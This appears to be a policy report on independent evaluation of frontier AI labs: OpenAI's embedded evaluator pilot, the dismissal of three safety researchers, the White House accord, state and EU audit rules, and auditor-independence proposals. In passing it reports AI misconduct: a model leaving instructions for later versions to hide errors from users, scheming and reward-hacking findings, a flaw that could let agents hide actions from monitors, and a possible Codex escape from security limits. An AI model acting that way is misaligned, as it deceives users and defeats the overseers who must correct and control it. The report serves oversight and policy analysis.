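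These terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood accepted when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, whereas Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

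### How much each evaluator will shape OpenAI's models

Goodfire will do more to change OpenAI's models than to assess them, which makes its role closer to consulting. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's researchers will look inside models during training for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. OpenAI's researchers will then use the findings to fix the models. The work could do a lot for safety, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

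Debugging can also make Goodfire's tools less reliable. Suppose its researchers find an internal signal that tends to appear when a model is deceiving a user. If OpenAI keeps adjusting the training until the signal disappears, it may get an honest model or one that deceives without producing the signal. Goodfire could guard against this by withholding some of its detectors from the people who train the model, much as an evaluator withholds test scenarios.

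Goodfire has commercial reasons to please OpenAI too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches. A price of $5 billion would have been four times Goodfire's February valuation. Its managers reportedly expected to do better by staying independent and selling to several developers, of which OpenAI is one of the largest. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, so a rival has a small stake in a company now looking inside OpenAI's models.

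Apollo's role is closer to an auditor's. It will test four claims that OpenAI would like to be able to make:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

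OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, and an argument that a model is safe to train or use internally would need claims like these. Such an argument depends heavily on whether OpenAI can detect the reasoning. If it can't, it learns much less from tests that provoke no subversion, or from months of internal use in which nobody notices any. Apollo could find no evidence against the other claims without settling the main question.

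While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI found those instructions and published the finding, but a model that never wrote its plans down would be harder to catch.

Apollo may end up judging its own work. In 2025 it helped OpenAI develop tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another aim. The two organisations also tried to reduce scheming by training models to read and reason about rules against it before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious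 failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested. If OpenAI still relies on those tests or that kind of training, Apollo has a stake in finding that they work.

Apollo Research's work with OpenAI has also produced unwelcome results. Apollo cites joint work showing that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users or OpenAI's leaders asked for. An evaluator afraid of embarrassing its partner would probably not have publicised that finding.

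Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than its models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes tests of whether agents get around explicit bans, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. It also acknowledges that fixed tests can mislead. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected them to behave better when they knew they were being watched. Its tests can apparently make a model look either better or worse than it is, so an outside opinion on how far to trust them would be useful.

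If Transluce reports that the tests miss some kind of deception, OpenAI will probably add a test for it. The assessment planned for early 2027 would examine the tests in more depth and cover how their results affect decisions to release a model. By then Transluce could be reviewing tests that exist because of its own advice, though the conflict would be mild because OpenAI would write them itself. The planned assessment may create a bigger conflict, because its details aren't final and Transluce needs OpenAI's agreement to go ahead.

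Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, so the most important findings could go unpublished. However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disputes directly to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. This gives the committee a source of information that management doesn't control, which strengthens oversight more than any other published term in these agreements.

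METR will look for misbehaviour in only one reinforcement learning run, but it can set its own priorities, search the records and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI may use the results to change later runs, but METR will mostly be reporting on something that OpenAI built.

METR and OpenAI have agreed only in outline on a second project, another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which would carry more risk of self-review. In the summer, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape their security limits and act with a user's full permissions. METR would now be testing repairs that its own findings prompted, but it has not yet verified them, so a retest would still be useful.

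### The attestation rule

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say without either independent proof or a formal attestation, in which OpenAI confirms the information. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI includes attestation in its general protocols for embedded assessments, so other evaluators may face a similar rule.

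Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two days because it was slowing down a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap, subject to redactions. Without those records, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, readers of Apollo's report may learn that OpenAI would not attest to something, but not that anyone switched off a monitor.

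The rule has a sensible purpose. Employees misremember things, pass on rumours and see only part of a project, so an evaluator that published one engineer's impression as fact could be badly wrong. OpenAI might also allow fewer conversations if anything said in them could appear in a public report.

But the rule most limits publication of the facts that records are least likely to contain. A log can record when an alert went off but may not record who decided to ignore it or why. In June OpenAI's staff let its hacking tests continue after an alert, and the public knows this because OpenAI chose to disclose it. If an employee had told Apollo instead, Apollo might have been unable to publish it.

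A request for attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked. If only five people knew about the monitor, their managers could probably guess who it was. An engineer who realises this may keep quiet, and Apollo may hesitate to ask OpenAI about a story that could get its source into trouble.

Newspapers often ask a company to comment on an unconfirmed claim, then print both the claim and the reply. Apollo could do the same and state clearly that it had not confirmed the claim. Readers would learn more than they do from a note about a refused attestation, but the engineer would still need protection.

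### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI replied the next day. Both sides agree that OpenAI said it had lost trust in the researchers, but they disagree about whether it had good reason to lose trust and why it fired them.

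OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It also said it forgives mistakes made in good faith and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

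Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody explained what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason he was fired.

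Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, as reported in the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, carried by Scripps News, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that OpenAI's remaining staff would see that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

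The accounts are partly compatible. Someone could break a rule about confidential information while talking to METR, which would fit both OpenAI's statement and the reason Korbak says he heard. Even then, it would be unclear whether the rule was clear, whether dismissal was fair, or whether the researchers' criticism influenced the decision, as they believe and OpenAI denies. The public can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information was involved. The Safety and Security Committee is better placed to find out, because it could ask to see the investigation and compare these cases with others in which employees shared information with evaluators.

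### Evaluators' need for candid employees

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, evaluators may now find it harder to get honest answers. Outsiders often don't know which records exist, which tests the engineers distrust or which results surprised them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI's staff have seen METR's main contact at the company lose his job. He says it was because of how he talked to METR, while OpenAI says only that he mishandled sensitive information. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less. If the dismissals were justified, OpenAI has even more reason to explain the rule, because its staff need to know what to avoid.

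The list of approved employees might help with this, because people on it know that OpenAI has authorised them to speak and don't have to risk guessing. But OpenAI chooses the list and could leave off the people with the most serious complaints, although it says that evaluators can ask to speak to others.

A stronger arrangement would let evaluators choose some interviewees at random and speak to them privately, as METR proposed in October. OpenAI would also have to promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering questions within stated limits. Those limits could still protect its secrets by excluding topics such as the design of an unreleased model.

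### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot therefore does not appear to deliver what Altman promised in September, though OpenAI may still do so later.

The dismissed researchers think OpenAI is retreating. Balesni said he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. All three say the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They are in a bitter dispute with the company, but critics with no such dispute have raised similar objections.

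Von Arx objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticised Anthropic's revised scaling policy, called METR's project extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

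In October METR had proposed a much wider survey of how a developer's models misbehave, including an analysis of internal incidents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wanted outside researchers to have, ideally, access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was less extensive. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also objected that the company could set different terms for each evaluator.

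METR was not in a strong position to insist on more. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did only three without a company's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone can download.

Every Transluce employee who takes part also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would check people who were going to handle its secrets, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce should therefore report any rejection and the reason OpenAI gives.

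OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for testing key safety claims. OpenAI's protocols, developed with input from the evaluators, include secure workspaces, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

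Apollo Research made an argument before the pilot that supports this gradual approach. It argued that developers have little reason to give outsiders deep access because nobody yet knows how best to check a training run for scheming, but that outsiders can't develop good methods without seeing how developers train their models. Apollo suggested starting with tests of checkpoints, then inspecting training data, and eventually reviewing the training process itself. Its agreement with OpenAI already goes beyond testing checkpoints, because Apollo can examine datasets and reinforcement learning records, including the models' reasoning and rewards.

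A fixed scope also makes it easier to tell whether an evaluator has done its job. If a resident team with a broad remit publishes nothing for six months, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, ran out of time or met obstacles. Apollo has promised two reports on stated questions, including an account of any it could not assess. Six people working for four months is also two person-years of work, far more than METR had for its August investigation.

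Transluce has less room for delay because the pilot lasts six weeks, or about 30 working days, and runs through the Christmas holidays. If OpenAI took a week to answer a request for another set of transcripts, Transluce would lose a sixth of its time.

Narrow, short projects are a reasonable way to begin, but OpenAI should have included one about its own conduct. None of the questions announced in November is about how people at OpenAI respond when a monitor raises an alert. Examining a sample of past alerts would require little secret information about how OpenAI builds its models, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to leave out such a project.

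### Results by December 2026

None of the four evaluators appears to have published findings from the new programme by early December. Transluce was about to begin its six weeks, and Apollo had not announced a starting date. The October summary by METR and Redwood came from the earlier pilot and described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI has expanded the monitoring since then.

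Transluce could publish its report early in 2027. It has promised to list the extra access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Outsiders can use this to check whether OpenAI is deepening its evaluators' access as it said it would.

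## What the White House accord and the law require

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to let independent outsiders check their safety controls. Evaluators were still negotiating access to both companies at the time. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The EU already has rules on outside evaluators, and California is setting up a register of AI auditors. None of these measures gives an evaluator the power to stop a release.

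### The accord's four layers

President Trump signed the accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that the signers agreed to:

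1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that faults get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal and outside reviewers, and makes sure that faults get fixed.

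The internal team must both check the controls and see that faults are fixed, and these jobs can conflict. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as requiring the team to ensure that the controls are "operating as intended, and that any issues are remediated". A team responsible for getting a fault fixed has a reason to conclude that the fix worked. The conflict is small if engineers design the fix and the team only confirms that they finished it, but larger if the team helps with the design, which the accord allows.

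Under the three lines model, internal audit would take no part in the repair and would check it afterwards. The accord mentions internal auditors among the people who report to the board committee, but a company doesn't have to keep them separate from the repair team.

Because the outside evaluator takes no part in repairs, someone other than the internal team can judge them. The evaluator also reports to the board committee, so directors need not rely on management's account of the findings. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already works similarly.

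A more serious weakness is that the internal team and the outside evaluator both judge whether the controls work as intended, but the developer decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company builds a monitor that catches hacking but not deception. An evaluator could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, and the company would have met its commitment without anyone checking for deception.

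The internal team also needs executives who listen to it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord commits each company to "empower" its internal team, but that could mean anything from a right to ask questions to a right to halt training.

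### What the accord leaves out

The accord does not specify who chooses the outside evaluator, how often the evaluator reports or whether the public sees the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore pick its own evaluator and negotiate terms with it. Anthropic could probably satisfy the third layer with either METR, which can publish without Anthropic's approval, or SecureBio, which needs that approval. It might even be able to use Faculty, whose parent company, Accenture, helps sell Claude.

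Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent checks on the quality of assessments. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so rules like these would probably bring it business. Desai's argument is still sound, because the accord does not prevent a company from having its controls assessed by the firm that designed them.

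A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". A company that falsely told customers or investors it was following the accord might face a deception claim under other laws. Amodei signed for Anthropic and told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of the gaps. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Even if the meetings are lawful, the companies would write the standards for their own assessors.

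The government could write them instead. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, though he did not say who would sit on it or how it would work. A federal task force he announced on 4 October has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Rules in the EU, Illinois and California

| | EU code of practice | Illinois | California |
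|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outside assessment? | Companies that signed the code, for their most capable models, with two exceptions | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Nobody; hiring a verifier is voluntary |
| What makes the assessor independent? | The assessor must be external and independent; the listed qualifications mostly concern skill and security | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay cannot depend on the result | Verifiers must be independent of those they assess, under requirements the state sets |
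| May the assessor also advise? | The listed qualifications don't rule it out | Yes, and the report must include any recommendations | Depends on the state's requirements |
| Who receives the report? | The EU's AI Office | The developer, then two state authorities and the public, with redactions | There may be no report |
| Can the assessor stop a release? | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No |

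### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the detailed rules on outside evaluators are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Companies can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following the code, and those that don't sign it must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed after the Commission published the code in July 2025, but Meta refused. Fourteen months later Meta signed the White House accord, which also promises outside evaluation but has no regulator to enforce it.

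The code's safety rules cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies that signed the code must test such a model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

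The allowance for a failed search is realistic, since only a few dozen organisations do this work, but it creates a poor incentive. A developer could offer evaluators too little time and, if they declined, argue that none were available. The AI Office would have to check what the developer offered as well as whether it searched.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. These criteria screen for competence and care, but they would not exclude an evaluator who had helped the developer design its safeguards.

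The developer must give the AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also explain how it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, justify that decision. A regulator can therefore question the choice of evaluator, which nobody has the authority to do under the White House accord.

The EU also separates finding a problem from acting on it. The outside evaluator tests the model and the developer decides whether to release it, but the Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate one. These enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect under the Act in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them.

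### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first American state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to need one, whichever is later.

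Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it has. The framework must cover matters such as how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, decides on releases and manages the risks of using models internally. But the developer sets its own thresholds, so it could pass the audit with a weak framework. It can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the law had applied when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, an auditor would then have checked the company against the new policy.

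The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. This assessment could be more valuable than the check against the framework. At OpenAI, an auditor would probably have to consider whether the Safety Advisory Group has enough authority, given that the chief executive can overrule it.

The Act's test of independence is financial, but the Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but a consulting contract might not, because the Act lets the developer pay for the audit itself and so cannot treat every payment as a financial interest. On a narrow reading, a firm could design a developer's safety procedures and audit them a few months later. The definition would matter if Accenture were to audit Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group.

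Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. Illinois could interpret this to include the accounting profession's limits on auditing one's own work, but an explicit ban in the law would have been safer.

Even an auditor who sells a developer no other services can end up reviewing their own advice. When the auditor finds an important departure from the rules, the report must include any recommendations for improvement. If the developer adopts them and hires the same auditor the next year, the auditor will be judging procedures they recommended. The Act doesn't limit how long a developer can keep an auditor, or stop a developer from replacing one who wrote a critical report.

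Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to evidence, a right METR lacked when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which will slow them but shouldn't stop them from finding a problem.

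The completed report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the agency that handles emergency management and homeland security. The developer decides what to redact. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It can also redact any copy that officials ask to see. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to bring a case without having read the most important passages.

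The Act's whistleblower provisions protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to act, but they do not mention auditors. Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. An employee who spoke just as openly to an Illinois auditor would have no clear protection under these provisions, though other laws might help. Adding auditors to the list of people to whom staff can report would be a simple fix.

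Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so an auditor's finding could become evidence against it. Developers therefore have some reason to take the audit seriously, but also a reason to write frameworks they can easily follow.

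### California's auditors and the FRONTIER Act

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how private verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. According to a State Senate press release, the SB 813 scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January.

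BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed amendments to SB 813 in August that removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and plans for the state to write minimum standards. The amendments also made clear that developers don't have to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to build, release or operate AI in California, so a verifier cannot delay a system by refusing to approve it.

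California's laws do more to regulate assessors than to regulate developers. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which verifiers qualify for registration and set procedures for suspending them. A verifier that assesses a client too favourably could lose its registration, and with it the ability to do this work for anyone else. Private evaluators elsewhere mostly have to worry about displeasing the developer. The risk of losing registration gives verifiers a useful incentive to be critical, provided the agency has staff who can recognise a bad assessment.

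The rules on conflicts of interest will matter most to independence. A ban on auditing a recent employer, for instance, would stop an engineer who left OpenAI from auditing it a month later, but it might not cover a consultant who had advised OpenAI without being an employee.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She saw the two laws as groundwork for later requirements, which seems plausible for California because legislators could make audits compulsory without first deciding who is fit to carry them out.

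In late October 2026, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act but had not passed it. Crowell & Moring report that the bill includes many of the accord's principles, such as internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. Making these principles law would let the government enforce them, but a bill that copied the accord's wording would still let developers choose their evaluators.

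Developers can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated, as long as it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. If the FRONTIER Act did not meet that standard, developers would still need the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode state law.

### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test models before release, tell developers what they found and sometimes test the fixes. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so a developer cannot reward them with fees or a larger contract. But access is largely voluntary, and a developer that disliked an institute's findings could give it less time with the next model or a less capable version of it.

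In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement broader than the American institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It lets companies give the government access to their most advanced models for thirty days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026).

Thirty days is a long time by the industry's recent standards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after early tests suggested that it might be Critical in cybersecurity. To allow a full thirty-day review, OpenAI would have had to start the review before it knew how dangerous the model might be or delay the release, and a voluntary scheme leaves that choice to the developer.

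The June order also combines assessment with influence, because officials use the time both to identify cybersecurity threats and to address them. It makes sense for a government to act on a dangerous flaw it finds, but this creates a threat of self-review if the same officials later retest the repair.

Public funding creates its own conflict of interest. Business Standard reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins" and rejects calls to slow development. CAISI is part of the government he leads, so its staff may hesitate to publish a finding that would delay an American model. The British institute is less exposed to that pressure. It needs the cooperation of American companies, but it published an unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra in September.

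Neither institute can block a release. Developers may still take their warnings more seriously than a private evaluator's, because a developer that ignored a warning and then caused serious harm would have to explain itself to a government that can pass laws. Ending a government institute's access would also embarrass a developer more than declining to renew a contract with a nonprofit. If the institutes had a legal right to test models before release, they could publish an unwelcome result without risking their access to the next model.

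## Proposals to separate auditing from advice, and the evidence for them

A legal right to test a model would protect an evaluator's access, but it would not stop the evaluator from judging its own advice or trying to please a company that pays it. Most proposals for preventing these problems borrow from financial auditing. They try to cut one of four ties between evaluator and developer: advice, money, personal connections, and the developer's control over the report. The evidence for all of these proposals is limited, and the strongest comes from factories in India.

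### Bans on auditing one's own advice

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing the company and another $27 million for other work for it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company while also keeping its books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit or acting as its management. The firm may still sell that client tax advice and some other services if the audit committee of the client's board approves in advance. It may sell any amount of consulting to companies it doesn't audit.

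*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similarly strict boundary between auditing and consulting for AI. Miles Brundage was an early member of Axon's ethics board. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, so the rules would bind their own employers. Those organizations would also benefit if more developers paid for audits or gave auditors access.

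AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, also emphasises independence. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the result, lets evaluators choose their methods, and requires them to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

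Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers exaggerated more after disclosing this interest, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. California's new law on AI auditors goes beyond disclosure and forbids auditors from evaluating their own prior work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

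The main drawback of a ban is that a developer needs two teams instead of one, when few are available. Both teams need access to confidential systems, and the second has to learn what the first already knows.

A ban is also hard to define. The services that Sarbanes-Oxley prohibits are sold under contract, so breaches are fairly easy to spot, but AI evaluators often influence developers through unpaid comments. A ban on consulting contracts would have covered Accenture's business with Anthropic, but not METR's advice to Anthropic about how to train its models. A ban on all advice would go too far, because an evaluator can hardly explain why a safeguard failed without hinting at how to fix it.

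A workable rule would let evaluators explain a fault and say what evidence would convince them that the developer had fixed it. An evaluator who also chose or built the repair would have to leave the retest to another organisation.

### Studies of consulting fees

American companies began disclosing what they paid their auditors for other services in 2001, and researchers soon looked for signs that these payments had compromised audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied about 3,000 companies. Those that paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts, and their managers made larger discretionary adjustments to profits. Both can be signs of manipulated accounts.

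Other researchers didn't find the same pattern. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) reported that the link with profit adjustments largely disappeared once they allowed for differences in the companies' performance. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that, among more than 1,100 companies in financial distress, auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to warn investors that the business might fail.

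Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no clear link between companies having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing financial systems or doing internal audit work. Sarbanes-Oxley had banned auditors from providing both services to companies they audited. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditors had learned more about the business.

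Future consulting fees may affect auditors' judgment more than current ones. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs that, before Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors were more lenient with clients that later bought more consulting from them.

All these studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy, so they can't cleanly separate the effect of the fees from other differences between the companies. They also rely on indirect signs of a bad audit. Together, they give only weak support for the idea that consulting usually corrupts auditors.

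This is some reason to doubt that a ban would make AI evaluations much more honest. But financial auditors who miss a fraud face lawsuits and inspections, which may have kept many of them careful despite the fees. AI evaluators rarely face either. Much of the consulting that accountants sold was also unrelated to the accounts they audited, whereas an AI evaluator usually advises on the same safeguards it will assess.

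A ban could still be worthwhile if it made auditors appear more independent. Francis and Ke (2006) found that share prices responded less to earnings surprises at companies that paid their auditors high consulting fees, so investors apparently trusted those accounts less. Even an accurate AI evaluation is of little use to the public if nobody believes it.

### Pooled funds

Even with a ban on advice, the developer would usually still choose and pay its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues argue that an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want future work or access, and they suggest limiting how much of a firm's revenue comes from any one client. Other professions commonly set a threshold of 10% or 15%, which would be difficult to meet in AI. A firm that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need seven clients to keep each below 15% and eleven to keep each below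 10%, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members.

They also list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy. They want progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026 but recommend none of them, because so little evidence exists.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) favour a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

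Contributing would be a small burden for companies of this size, but deciding who controls the fund is harder. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, but the Forum depends on the same developers. If contributions were voluntary, companies that disliked the fund's choices could threaten to withdraw. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but one committee would then decide which evaluators could stay in business, and evaluators might start writing to please the committee. Publishing the committee's reasons for each choice would help. The fund also couldn't make developers give its evaluators access to their systems.

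### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the choice and payment of auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. The factories normally choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

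The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work.
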